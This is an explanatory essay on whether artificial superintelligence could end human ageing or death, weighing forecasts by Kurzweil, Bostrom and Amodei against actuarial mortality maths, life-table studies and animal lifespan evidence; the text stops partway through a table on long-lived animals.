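# Could artificial superintelligence end human mortality? Ageing, entropy and the limits of intelligence

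## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Ageing is the rise in a person's risk of death, and the loss of function, after maturity. In a rich country, a healthy person in their early twenties has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying within a year, while a 100-year-old has about a one-in-three chance. Most deaths in rich countries now come from diseases that are rare in the young, so a treatment that stopped ageing would improve survival more than curing any single illness.

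People have looked for a way to end human mortality for as long as there are records. In the 2020s, several people who build artificial intelligence, and some philosophers who write about it, began to say that a superintelligence could find one. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field of thought. The claims differ more than their headlines suggest. Some are about disease, some about ageing and some about death from any cause, and only some give a date.

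### The claims made in 2026

The best-known forecast comes from Ray Kurzweil, a 78-year-old American inventor and forecaster who has worked on AI at Google. He expects "longevity escape velocity" by about 2032. Aubrey de Grey coined the phrase in 2004 for a state in which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, from MIT News, covers an October 2025 lecture at MIT in which Kurzweil said that by then "you'll get back an entire year from scientific progress" for each year lived, and more than a year after that. The people most diligent about their health would benefit first. Kurzweil repeated the forecast in 2026, and Antipov (2026), in *Год прожит — год возвращён* ("A year lived, a year returned"), links it to a February interview in Boston Magazine. By June, a clip of the forecast had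 circulated worldwide, according to Hopewell (2026) in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*.

Kurzweil has given slightly different dates. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, put the date at around 2030 for "the most diligent and informed people". In an interview that June, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he gave a range of 2029 to 2035, of which 2032 is the midpoint. His dates are this early because he expects computers to take over the slow part of medicine. The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026) reports his prediction that researchers will run trials on "simulated humans" by 2030 and will be able to go through all the possible treatments for a problem by 2032. Hopewell, writing for an investors' newsletter, notes that Kurzweil's successful predictions are mostly about computing, and that his predictions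 about medicine have tended to set dates that were too early.

Kurzweil does not say that anyone will be immortal by 2032. When the Science Friday host recalled an old prediction that people might live forever, he answered, "That's not exactly what I'm saying", adding that a 20-year-old with decades of life expectancy can still die tomorrow in an accident. Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, lists violence, disasters and infections among the causes of death that would remain. Kurzweil's hopes go further than that forecast. Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025) gives his personal goal as not dying at all, and a passage of the book that Fortune printed describes people backing up their minds on computers from the mid-2040s, after which, Kurzweil asks, "how could we die, anyway?" These are two forecasts, a medical one for the early 2030s and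 a much stranger one for the 2040s, and evidence for the first does little to support the second.

Greg Brockman, the president and co-founder of OpenAI, spoke about death at the WSJ Tech conference in early November 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026) quotes him as expecting "real delivery and real significant strides" in biology, health and the curing of diseases over the next 12 to 18 months. He also spoke of "thinking about death becoming a choice" and added, "All of this is possible", but he gave no date or mechanism for death becoming a choice. Elon Musk went further earlier in the year, calling longevity, or "semi-immortality", an extremely solvable problem. He argued that the whole body ages in step, so it must be following a program that someone could change.

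The largest lifespan figure in circulation is 1,400 years, which comes from Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom wants to know how much risk of catastrophe people alive today should accept in return for getting superintelligence sooner. He assumes, rather than forecasts, that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average lifespan of about 1,400 years. Many people in the model die far younger than that and many live far longer. He calls the assumption conservative, since a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. For the medicine itself, he refers to earlier writing, including an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who has speculated that AI could double the human lifespan within five to ten years. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher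 Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (25 November 2026) repeated the figure, with a subheading that called it hypothetical and said it has no clinical evidence behind it. An earlier El.kz item, *AI could extend human lifespan to 1,400 years*, expressed less doubt and reported the figure as Bostrom's statement about the average human lifespan.

### Risk of death, in numbers

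The hazard rate is the chance of dying per year for someone still alive at a given age. It can be calculated from any table of remaining life expectancy. In the US Social Security Administration's table, as reported in 24 Канал's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* (2026), a man of 60 has 21.79 years left on average and a man of 61 has 21.04. If no man died between those birthdays, the figure at 60 would be one year plus 21.04, or 22.04. The actual figure is 0.25 years lower because some men do die, each losing about 21.5 years. Dividing 0.25 by 21.5 gives a hazard of about 1.16% a year. The same calculation for women, with 24.73 and 23.90 years left, gives about 0.7%.

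In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that the adult hazard rises exponentially. In modern populations it doubles about every eight years, and this regularity is the Gompertz law. Starting from the 60-year-old man and doubling or halving in eight-year steps gives these values:

| Age | Hazard per year | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.07% | 1 in 1,400 |
| 44 | 0.29% | 1 in 340 |
| 60 | 1.16% | 1 in 86 |
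| 76 | 4.6% | 1 in 22 |
| 92 | 19% | 1 in 5 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 in 3 |

The value at 100 is close to what American tables show for men. The value at 28 falls inside the range of 0.05% to 0.08% that Bostrom gives for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries, but American men in their late twenties in fact die at more than twice that rate, mostly from accidents, overdoses, suicide and violence. Deaths of this kind depend much less on age, and actuaries handle them by adding a constant to the Gompertz curve:

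hazard at age *x* = *c* + *h* × 2^((*x* − 60)/8)

Here *h* is the part of the hazard at 60 that comes from ageing, and *c* is background mortality, the hazard that would remain without ageing. Ending ageing means stopping the doubling, but ending death would also require reducing *c* to zero, which no treatment for ageing does.

Life expectancy is the average number of years people live, or have left, at given hazard rates. Worldwide, it is about 73 years at birth, which is the average age today's newborns would reach if the hazard at every age stayed at its current level throughout their lives. The median, the age that half of people reach, is a few years higher in most countries because deaths in childhood and youth pull the average down.

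Maximum lifespan is the greatest age reached in a population. For humans it is 122 years and 164 days, the age at which Jeanne Calment died in Arles in August 1997. Nikolay Zak, a Russian mathematician, argued in 2018 that Calment's daughter had taken over her identity, but most demographers who have examined the case reject this. In a model, some tiny fraction of people will survive to any given age unless the hazard reaches 100%, so a modelled maximum is meaningful only if the modeller specifies the fraction still alive at that age, such as one in a thousand or one in a billion.

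### Why the average doubled and the record did not

Friend (2025), in *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It*, writes that life spans have roughly doubled since 1900. That is true of world life expectancy, which was a little over 30 in 1900. Countries that industrialised early started higher and took longer to double. In England and Wales, life expectancy rose from about 41 in the 1870s to about 81 now. Kurzweil's argument relies on the idea that this kind of progress can speed up, so it matters where the extra years came from.

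Many of the years added to life expectancy came from preventing deaths in childhood. Suppose that three of every ten children die in their first year and the rest live to 60 on average. Life expectancy at birth is then about 42. If doctors save all of those children, it rises to 60, even though adults live no longer than before. Something like this happened on a large scale. In 1900 the leading causes of death in America were pneumonia, tuberculosis and diarrhoea. Sanitation and antibiotics removed most of them, and heart disease, cancer, stroke and Alzheimer's disease took their place. Adults also gained years, but they gained fewer than children did, and later.

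Rich countries have nearly used up that source of extra years. Saving a one-year-old adds seventy or eighty years to a life, but saving a man of 85 adds only about six, because he is likely to die of another disease before long. Halving the hazard at every adult age would be a major achievement, but under the Gompertz law it would only give each person the risk of someone eight years younger, and so add at most about eight years to life expectancy. Gaining another eight years would require halving the hazard again.

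The data so far are consistent with this. S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, and colleagues studied mortality in the United States, Hong Kong and eight of the longest-lived countries between 1990 and 2019. 24 Канал reports that life expectancy in the eight countries and Hong Kong rose by 6.5 years on average, that the rise mostly slowed over the period, and that each added year required a larger reduction in mortality than the one before. That is less than three months per calendar year. Kurzweil puts the present rate at about four months, but his figure is for people already alive, whereas Olshansky's is for newborns.

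Far more people reach 100 than did in 1997, when Calment died at 122, but nobody has passed her record. The next-oldest person on record, Kane Tanaka of Japan, died in 2022 at 119. A fixed biological limit could explain this, but so could a steady, high death rate. The few reliable records of people past 110 suggest that about half of them die each year, though demographers dispute whether the death rate really levels off there. At that rate, one 110-year-old in about 4,100 reaches 122, and doubling the number of 110-year-olds raises the expected record by only one year. The long-standing record is therefore weak evidence for a fixed limit at 122. It is better evidence that a century of medicine has lowered the mortality curve without much changing its slope at the oldest ages. Ending ageing means changing that slope, which is a different task from lowering the curve.

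### Three objections and three questions

Sceptics give three reasons to doubt that a superintelligence could do that job. The first is that human bodies evolved to last long enough to raise children and can be repaired only so far. The second is that entropy destroys what repair would need. In physics, entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's state, while in ageing research it often means disorder or lost information. The third is that intelligence alone does not supply data, experiments or materials.

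Loose versions of all three appear in Friend's interviews with researchers and clinicians and in his own account of ageing. Eric Verdin, who runs the Buck Institute for Research on Aging in California, cited a recent paper in *Nature Aging* which concluded that people are already close to a biological ceiling. Friend blames ageing on "entropic forces", by which he means time, gravity and oxygen, a less exact usage than a physicist would want. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis says that humans think linearly while technology grows exponentially. Verdin replied that the biological problems also get exponentially harder the deeper one goes.

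These objections address more than one question. One is whether ending ageing is possible at all, meaning whether any set of treatments, however hard to discover, would keep a human being's hazard from rising. Only physics and biology can settle this, and the objections from evolution and entropy address it. Brockman's "possible" answers only this question.

Whether a superintelligence would find such treatments is a separate question. Bostrom declines to define superintelligence precisely. His argument about timing doesn't depend on a precise definition, but the answer to this question does. If the word meant a system able to do whatever physics allows, it could by definition find any treatment that is possible. A system that merely thinks far better than human experts might still lack the measurements it needs, so the objection about data and experiments applies to it.

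The claims also differ on timing, which determines who benefits, since by Bostrom's count about 170,000 people die every day. Kurzweil predicts 2032. De Grey gives roughly even odds for the mid-to-late 2030s, and the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050, according to Hopewell. Confident predictions have failed in this field before. In the 1990s, after a single mutation doubled the lifespan of a worm, the geroscientist Gordon Lithgow predicted on a bar napkin that mammalian lifespans would double within five years, and his colleague Simon Melov predicted more than that. Melov told Friend that huge breakthroughs are always five to ten years off, and that this horizon "has never gotten any closer".

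Olshansky calls escape velocity "voodoo demography". He and his colleagues think radical life extension is unlikely this century in the longest-lived countries unless scientists manage to slow biological ageing substantially, which he considers a goal worth pursuing. He and Kurzweil disagree widely about the date but may agree on whether ageing could be slowed.

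## Ending disease, ending ageing and ending death are different things

### Curing one disease at a time

Cancer and heart disease together kill about half of all Americans, but curing either one would add only a few years to life expectancy. *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* (2013), from the US National Center for Health Statistics, estimates the gains by removing one cause of death at a time and leaving every other cause at its usual rate. A newborn had a 31% chance of eventually dying of heart disease and a 22% chance of dying of cancer. Ending heart disease would have added almost four years to life expectancy at birth, and ending cancer more than three.

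The gain in average lifespan equals the share of people a cure saves multiplied by the extra years each of them lives. Curing cancer would save 22% of people and raise the average by about three years, so each person saved would live about 14 more years before dying of something else. That is a lot for the patient, but the average for everyone rises much less because the other 78% would not have died of cancer and gain nothing from the cure.

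*What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?*, by the demographer Keyfitz (1977), argues that the benefit of a cure depends on how soon the people saved die of something else. Cancer then caused about 18% of American deaths, so a cure might seem to cut deaths by 18%, or to make no difference in the end because everyone dies of something. Keyfitz called this the Taeuber paradox, after Conrad Taeuber, who had drawn attention to it. Ending tuberculosis and deaths in childbirth had lengthened life considerably because the victims were young. Cancer patients died only about ten years younger than heart patients, and at 1964 death rates a cure would have given American men 2.265 more years. Keyfitz regarded such estimates as upper limits because they assume that people saved from cancer would be as healthy as others their age, when many would be more prone to other diseases.

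Real progress against cancer has added similarly little to life expectancy. In Spain, the age-adjusted death rate from cancer fell by about 30% between 1980 and 2024. Life expectancy rose by 9.0 years for men and 8.1 for women, but the fall in cancer deaths accounted for only 0.62 and 0.80 of those years, according to *Changes in life expectancy due to trends in cancer mortality rates* (Llorca, Gómez-Acebo and colleagues, 2026).

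All the cure estimates so far hold death rates from other diseases constant, so they are a poor guide to what AI might do if it cured many diseases at once. Owen and Vaupel (1985), in *Anna's Life Expectancy*, dropped that assumption for Anna, a girl born in March 1984. If death rates from each cause kept changing as they had in the decade to 1978, she could expect to live to 86. Curing cancer as well would raise that to 96, a gain of ten years rather than the usual estimate of about two, because far fewer of the people saved from cancer would then die of heart disease.

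Curing cancer would add less life in poor countries, because people saved from it face higher risks from everything else. *Global patterns and trends in cancer-related premature death* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) puts the chance of dying of cancer between 30 and 69 at 5.9% in the least developed countries and 6.6% in the most developed. Ending those deaths would add only 0.76 years in the least developed countries, compared with 1.44 in the most developed. Curing several diseases together would therefore add more years than the single-disease figures suggest, and the Gompertz law gives a rough estimate of how many more.

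### Cutting every risk at once

Halving the risk of death at every adult age adds about eight years of life because the risk doubles about every eight years. If the Gompertz hazard at age *x* is *h* × 2^(*x*/8), where *h* is a constant, half of it is *h* × 2^((*x* − 8)/8), the hazard of someone eight years younger. The exact gain equals the doubling time. For American men in 2010–2019, *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* gives a growth rate of 0.085 a year, which implies a doubling time of 8.2 years.

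Larger cuts follow the same rule. Removing 90% of the risk at every age amounts to 3.3 halvings and adds about 27 years. Removing 99% adds about 53 years, and removing 99.9% adds about 80. Dario Amodei has speculated that AI could double the human lifespan. To do so without slowing ageing, it would have to eliminate about 99.9% of the risk of death at every adult age, because the remaining risk would keep doubling as people aged.

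Slowing the doubling has a different effect. The 60-year-old American man with a hazard of 1.16% had a hazard of about 0.09% at 30, if his risk followed the Gompertz curve. Half of the 30-year-olds on that curve die by 79. If a treatment lengthened the doubling time from age 30 onwards, the median would change as follows:

| Time for the hazard to double | Median age at death |
|---|---|
| 8 years | 79 |
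| 10 years | 88 |
| 16 years | 113 |
| 32 years | 164 |
| Never | about 830 |

If the risk of death doubled every ten years of age instead of every eight, life expectancy would rise slightly more than if every risk were halved. Slowing ageing a little extends life only modestly, and gaining centuries would require nearly stopping the doubling. *Substantial Health And Economic Returns From Delayed Aging* modelled a delay in ageing that added 2.2 years to life expectancy, but still valued it at $7.1 trillion over fifty years because people would spend most of the added time in good health.

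Keyfitz suggested in 1977 that cancer and heart disease might be alternative results of the ageing of body cells, in which case ending either one would achieve little. "The proper entity to attack is the process of aging itself," he wrote. Curing disease would end ageing if medicine completely removed every cause of death that becomes more common with age, because ending ageing means that the hazard of death stops rising with age. Curing most of those diseases, or curing all of them in most patients, would leave the doubling of that hazard in place.

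### How long people would live without ageing

Once the hazard stops rising, survival is easy to calculate. Let λ be the constant hazard per year and *S*(*t*) the fraction of people still alive after *t* years. In a short time d*t*, a fraction λ d*t* of the survivors die, so d*S*/d*t* = −λ*S*. Starting with everyone alive, the solution is:

*S*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*)

The mean number of years lived is the area under this curve, which is 1/λ. Half of the people have died when e^(−λ*t*) = 1/2, so the median is ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ. The median is lower than the mean because a few very long lives raise the mean.

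Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years assumes a constant death rate of 0.07% a year (λ = 0.0007). This gives a mean lifespan of 1,429 years and a median of 990. About 7% of people would die within the first hundred years, 37% would outlive the average and 3% would still be alive after 5,000 years. The two ends of his range, 0.05% and 0.08%, give means of 2,000 and 1,250 years. Because the risk of death doesn't rise with age, a person who had already lived for 900 years would have the same 1,429 years ahead, on average, as a 20-year-old.

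He assumes rejuvenation. A treatment that only stopped further ageing would do much less for people who are already old. A man of 60 whose annual risk of death stayed at 1.16% would live another 86 years on average, instead of about 22. A man of 76 whose risk stayed at 4.6% would live another 22 years on average.

Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026), in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, calculated a similar baseline as a starting point for measuring the effect of DNA damage. Using Swiss death rates since 1998, they held the hazard constant at its level for various ages and calculated the median survival time for each, along with a "maximum", defined as the time at which one person in 100,000 is still alive. The yearly risks below follow from their medians.

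| Age at which the hazard is frozen | Risk of death per year | Median, in years | One in 100,000 still alive, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 15,000 | 10,395 | 172,665 |
| 20 | 1 in 2,900 | 1,992 | 33,088 |
| 30 | 1 in 2,500 | 1,759 | 29,221 |
| 110 | about 1 in 2 | 1 | 12 |

Efimov and colleagues use the figures for age 30, when the exponential rise in mortality typically begins and most people face the ordinary risks of adult life. Their 1,759 years is a median, while Bostrom's 1,400 is a mean. The Swiss mean is about 2,540 years, about 80% higher than Bostrom's. Both use the same formula, so the whole difference comes from λ, which is 0.039% a year for the Swiss and 0.07% for Bostrom. Bostrom uses a round number for developed countries in general, while Efimov and colleagues chose Switzerland because it had the lowest risk at age 30 among the countries with the longest recent records.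 American men in their late twenties have more than twice Bostrom's hazard, and freezing it at that level would give a mean of 700 years at most.

The figure of 29,221 years depends on the chosen survival threshold and is not a limit of any kind. Changing the threshold from one survivor in 100,000 to one in a billion would raise the figure to about 52,600 years with no change in anyone's body.

Freezing the risk of death at its level at age eight instead of age 30 multiplies every figure by six. Eight-year-olds are safer mainly because they have outlived the dangers of infancy, do not yet drive, drink or go to work, and usually have an adult watching them. Ageing explains little of the difference, since a 20-year-old's body is not failing, so a drug that stopped ageing would not lower adults' risk to that of an eight-year-old.

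All these numbers are based on the assumption that everyone has the same risk. If risk varies between people, the mean lifespan is longer for the same average hazard. Suppose half of a population has a hazard of 0.02% a year and the other half 0.12%. The average hazard at the start is 0.07%, but the mean lifespan is about 2,900 years instead of 1,429, because the lower-risk half live for 5,000 years on average.

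A more serious problem is that the death rates come from a few peaceful decades. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population. One event of that size per century would add about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly risk of death and lower Bostrom's mean from 1,429 years to about 1,000. The Swiss records since 1998 include no such event, so projecting them forward for 29,000 years means assuming that none will happen again.

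### What surviving forever would require

Efimov and colleagues point out that a population without ageing is not immortal, since other causes of death eventually kill everyone in it. For anyone to have a chance of living forever, the hazard has to keep falling. If λ(*t*) is the hazard at time *t*, the chance of surviving to time *T* is e raised to minus the total hazard between now and *T*. The chance of never dying is therefore above zero only if the total hazard over all future time is finite.

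A constant hazard fails this test however small it is. If the hazard is one in a million per year, the mean lifespan is a million years and the median about 693,000. But the total hazard grows by one every million years, so after ten million years about one person in 22,000 is still alive, and the fraction continues to fall towards zero.

Even a hazard that falls towards zero can leave death certain eventually, if it falls too slowly. The table compares four possibilities, and all but the second start from Bostrom's 0.07% a year.

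| Hazard per year | Alive after a million years | Chance of never dying |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.07% | practically none | 0 |
| Constant at one in a million | 37% | 0 |
| 0.07% ÷ (1 + *t*/100) | 52% | 0 |
| Halves every 100 years | 90% | 90% |

In the third case the hazard drops to half after a century, a third after two centuries and a quarter after three. The total hazard still grows without limit, but so slowly that the median lifespan is about two million years. In the last case the total hazard never exceeds 0.101, so the chance of never dying is about 90% (e^(−0.101)). Most of the danger comes early, and anyone who survives the first thousand years or so is very likely to live indefinitely.

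Halving the hazard every century forever is an extreme requirement. Any danger with a fixed yearly chance that nobody can reduce, such as a large enough cosmic accident, would bring the chance of never dying back to zero, even if it struck only once in a billion years on average.

### Accidents, violence and infection

If the goal is a very long life rather than an endless one, reducing background mortality would matter far more without ageing than it does now. Keyfitz calculated that cutting every death rate by 1% would have lengthened the lives of American men in 1964 by only 0.2%. If the risk of death were the same at every age, the same cut would lengthen life by 1%. Halving every risk of death would add about eight years for people who age and about 1,400 years for people in Bostrom's scenario.

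Medicine has already shown that it can reduce deaths from infection. Keyfitz gives the gain in men's life expectancy from preventing 1% of the deaths from each cause. For tuberculosis of the lungs, the gain fell from 0.0194% in 1930 to 0.0012% in 1964, because doctors and public health officials had prevented most of those deaths by then. For road accidents, it rose slightly, from 0.0120% to 0.0129%. A superintelligence that could design vaccines and drugs quickly would probably reduce deaths from infection further, though it might also make it easier for someone to design a new pathogen.

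Accidental deaths could also fall a lot. In the Swiss figures, the risk for a 30-year-old is six times that for an eight-year-old with the same hospitals. Safer vehicles, machines that do dangerous jobs and faster rescue could close some of that gap without adults having to live like children. But people choose some of the remaining risk by climbing mountains, riding motorcycles or taking drugs, and more knowledge does not automatically lower this kind of risk. *The US life expectancy rebound*, a 2026 analysis of American death rates, reports that life expectancy rose by only 0.1 years between 2010 and 2019, mainly because of drug overdoses and slower progress against heart disease.

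People might see danger differently if they had a thousand years of life to lose. Bostrom cites the economists Hall and Jones, who argue that societies spend a larger share of their income on health as they become richer because the value of extra consumption falls faster than the value of extra years of life. He also expects a superintelligence that shares human aims to help prevent wars and reduce suicides caused by depression. War is the hardest of these to forecast because it depends on what governments want as well as what they know, and they would also have new weapons.

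If these measures together removed 90% of the background hazard, Bostrom's mean would rise to about 14,000 years. A healthy 20-year-old's risk of death today would have to fall 700-fold to reach one death per million people a year. No country has come close to that rate for any age group. Even the Swiss eight-year-olds have 67 times that risk. Bostrom mentions backup copies of minds as a more radical way to lengthen life, but the condition for surviving forever applies to copies too.

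"Immortality" is the wrong word for nearly all of this. Literally, it means that a person cannot die, which would require a risk of death of exactly zero at every moment. In Bostrom's main scenario everyone still dies, half of them within about a thousand years, and even the person whose risk halves every century has a 10% chance of ever dying. Biologists use the more exact term "negligible senescence" for animals whose death rate does not measurably rise with age, and it would fit people whose ageing had stopped. "Indefinite lifespan" is also accurate if it means only that there is no maximum age.

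## The argument that enough intelligence would solve ageing

Nobody has yet stopped the human hazard rate from rising with age. People who expect a superintelligence to manage it seldom spell out their reasoning in full, but it comes down to six premises:

1. Ageing has physical causes, meaning changes in molecules, cells and tissues.
2. No law of nature prevents someone from repairing those changes in a living adult as fast as they build up.
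3. What is missing is mainly knowledge and good designs, rather than materials or energy.
4. A superintelligence would supply the knowledge and the designs.
5. People could test the resulting treatments, manufacture them and deliver them to patients.
6. The system would be safe, and whoever controlled it would use it for this purpose.

If all six premises are true, ageing can be ended and would be. Someone who gave each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument a 53% chance. At 80% each, that falls to 26%. A low probability would not mean that ageing cannot be ended, because human scientists might end it without a superintelligence. The premises also don't include a date. Estimating one would require further assumptions about how fast the AI would make discoveries and how long testing would take.

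### Who accepts each premise

Sceptics and optimists both accept that ageing has physical causes, but they disagree about what kind. Elon Musk thinks the body follows a program that someone could change. Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, says in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *We are not programmed to die, says Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan* that genes do not program death, and that species have very different lifespans even though wear and tear happens in all living things. If he is right, there is probably no single program to change, and ending ageing would take many separate repairs. The premise that ageing has physical causes would be false if a body went on ageing after someone had reversed every physical difference between it and a young one.

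The physicist Richard Feynman gave the best-known defence of the idea that nature permits such repairs. In a 1964 lecture quoted in the blog post *Immortality* (2014), he said that "there is nothing in biology yet found that indicates the inevitability of death". He contrasted this with perpetual motion, which the known laws of physics rule out. This suggested to him that death was "not at all inevitable". His argument rests on the lack of a proof that death is inevitable, which is weaker than a proof that repair is possible. Biologists have since learned a lot about why natural selection never prevented ageing, but this doesn't show that engineers couldn't. The premise would fail if some damage destroyed information that no repair could recover, such as memories held in brain cells that have died.

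Ray Kurzweil and Dario Amodei rely most heavily on the idea that solving ageing mainly requires more knowledge. That idea would be wrong if biologists learned exactly how old tissue differs from young tissue and still had no way to reverse the differences.

Some early evidence bears on whether AI can supply the knowledge. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) describes how researchers used about 950 AI agents to search a huge DNA database. Mostly on their own, the agents found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the tool biologists use to edit genes. They found it in existing data, but Anthropic's experts do not know what it does, and learning that will probably take laboratory work. Other laboratories use AI for more routine jobs. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes agents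 that analyse and annotate data and coordinate research, tasks that can stretch a project into years. If AI systems better than any biologist worked on ageing for a decade and effective treatments arrived no faster, that would be strong evidence against this premise.

Optimists disagree about how treatments would be tested and delivered. Kurzweil expects simulated patients to replace most human trials, while Amodei expects real trials to go faster because the drugs will work better. Both would be wrong if researchers could learn whether a treatment slows ageing only by waiting for people to grow old.

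Few optimists take safety for granted. Nick Bostrom's paper on timing considers how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* reports that Amodei promised faster drug design but also warned of misuse and loss of human control. A catastrophe would make the last premise false, but so would less dramatic outcomes, such as the system's owners finding more profitable uses for it.

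### Amodei's compressed century

The most detailed forecast built on these premises is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. It forecasts the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Millions of copies would run at once, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and able to direct experiments through laboratory robots or human staff. This definition requires less than superintelligence. Amodei thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026, or much later.

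Amodei, who used to work in biology, argues that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one discovery a year, by which he means general tools such as CRISPR, genome sequencing and new kinds of microscope. He gives several reasons to think cleverer researchers would make more of these discoveries. The same few people often make several, which looks like skill rather than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. Successful projects were often small and cheap. And many discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them in parallel.

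From this, Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, compressing the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He calls the result the "compressed 21st century". He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in that time but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to follow others and cells and animals take time to grow. He also lists data, complexity, human institutions and physical law as limits on what intelligence can do.

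Amodei's reasons support the claim that better researchers would find new tools sooner, but they give weaker support to a tenfold speed-up in treating ageing. His examples are past successes, and discoveries that needed only a clever idea may be overrepresented among them. Research on ageing also depends unusually heavily on slow experiments, because the surest test of a drug is to see how long the treated animals live. Amodei recognises this, and thinks the most important thing missing may be a reliable biomarker of ageing, a measurement that would quickly show whether a treatment was working. The biomarker would have to remain accurate even when researchers were designing drugs to improve its readings, and many measurements become uninformative when they are used as targets in this way.

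### Where the lifespan of 150 comes from

Amodei expects the results of the compressed century to include a doubling of the human lifespan to 150. His main argument is that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, so another doubling in the 21st would be "on trend". He adds that once people live to 150, they may gain enough time to reach escape velocity, "though there's certainly no guarantee this is biologically possible".

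The trend leads to 150 only if life expectancy multiplies each century instead of rising by a fixed number of years. On his figures, it rose by 35 years in the 20th century, and adding another 35 to 75 gives 110. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed in 2002 that life expectancy in whichever country had the highest had risen in a straight line for 160 years, by about three months a year. Another century at that pace would add 25 years.

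Much of the past gain also came from saving children, as Amodei acknowledges. American life tables show how much smaller it was for people who had already grown up:

| Age already reached | Expected age at death, 1900 | Expected age at death, 2000 | Gain in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 47 | 77 | 30 |
| 20 | 63 | 78 | 15 |
| 65 | 77 | 83 | 6 |

Even if nobody in the United States died before 65, life expectancy would rise only from about 79 to about 85. Any further gain would have to come from people over 65 living longer. In the 20th century, a 65-year-old's remaining life expectancy rose by about half, from 12 years to almost 18. It is now about 20 years, and another rise of the same proportion would mean that people who reach 65 live to about 94 on average.

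Amodei grants that slowing ageing is biologically different from curing disease, but he replies that smooth trends in anything complicated are always the sum of very different parts, and that when one source of progress runs out, another tends to replace it. For example, falling death rates from heart disease kept life expectancy rising after child deaths had become rare. But those later gains also came from lowering the mortality curve, and a lifespan of 150 would require flattening it. On the Gompertz curve for American men, half of the 30-year-olds would live to 150 only if their risk of death doubled every 27 years instead of every eight.

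Amodei also supports the figure with results from animals, writing that existing drugs increase the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% "with limited ill effects". The best evidence for such drugs comes from mice, and the gains are near the bottom of his range. The US National Institute on Aging tests promising drugs on mice at three laboratories. Rapamycin, which doctors use to suppress the immune system, has lengthened median lifespan in those tests by up to about a quarter, though it also gave some mice cataracts and damaged their testes. In 2025 researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing in Cologne combined it with trametinib, a cancer drug, and raised maximum lifespan by about 26% in male mice and 32% in females.

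Scientists have lengthened the lives of rats by 32% or more, but mainly by feeding them less. The largest drug effect in rats was reported in a 2012 study, in which carbon molecules called fullerenes, dissolved in olive oil, nearly doubled lifespan. The study had six animals per group, and a later experiment in mice found no benefit. Even if a 32% gain carried over fully to people, it would raise a life expectancy of 80 to about 106.

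### What Amodei has said since

Amodei repeated the lifespan forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he said that "a doubling of the human lifespan is not at all crazy" and that AI might achieve it in five to ten years. He assumed that the doubling would otherwise take about 100 years, and the forecast depends heavily on that figure. If ordinary science would need 300 years, the same tenfold speed-up would cut that to 30.

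In November 2025, Dario Amodei explained the compressed century on the television programme *60 Minutes* by asking whether AI systems working with the best scientists could make progress ten times as fast. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* listed doubling the human lifespan among the things he thinks AI could help achieve.

Dario Amodei's prominent statements in 2026 have been about disease. In September, the Anthropic chief executive predicted that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, according to Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026). Jiemian News' *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026) includes his condition that AI be used at every stage of biomedical research and development. He went further in a video with which Anthropic began marketing its shares on 10 November,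 saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness in ten years is impossible, according to Constantin's *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026).

Amodei was more cautious about the same diseases in his 2024 essay. He expected some rare cancers to persist, thought that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse, and promised only "improved treatment" for heart disease. The newer claim, which he made to investors, is nevertheless much more modest about lifespan, because people would still age even if all four diseases disappeared.

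### Animals that outlive us

Amodei also points out that some turtles live for 200 years, so humans are "manifestly not at some theoretical upper limit". The documented records for tortoises fall slightly short of 200, but other animals have probably passed it:

| Animal | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bowhead whale | Slow chemical change in the lens of the eye | One male of about 211 years, give or take 35 |
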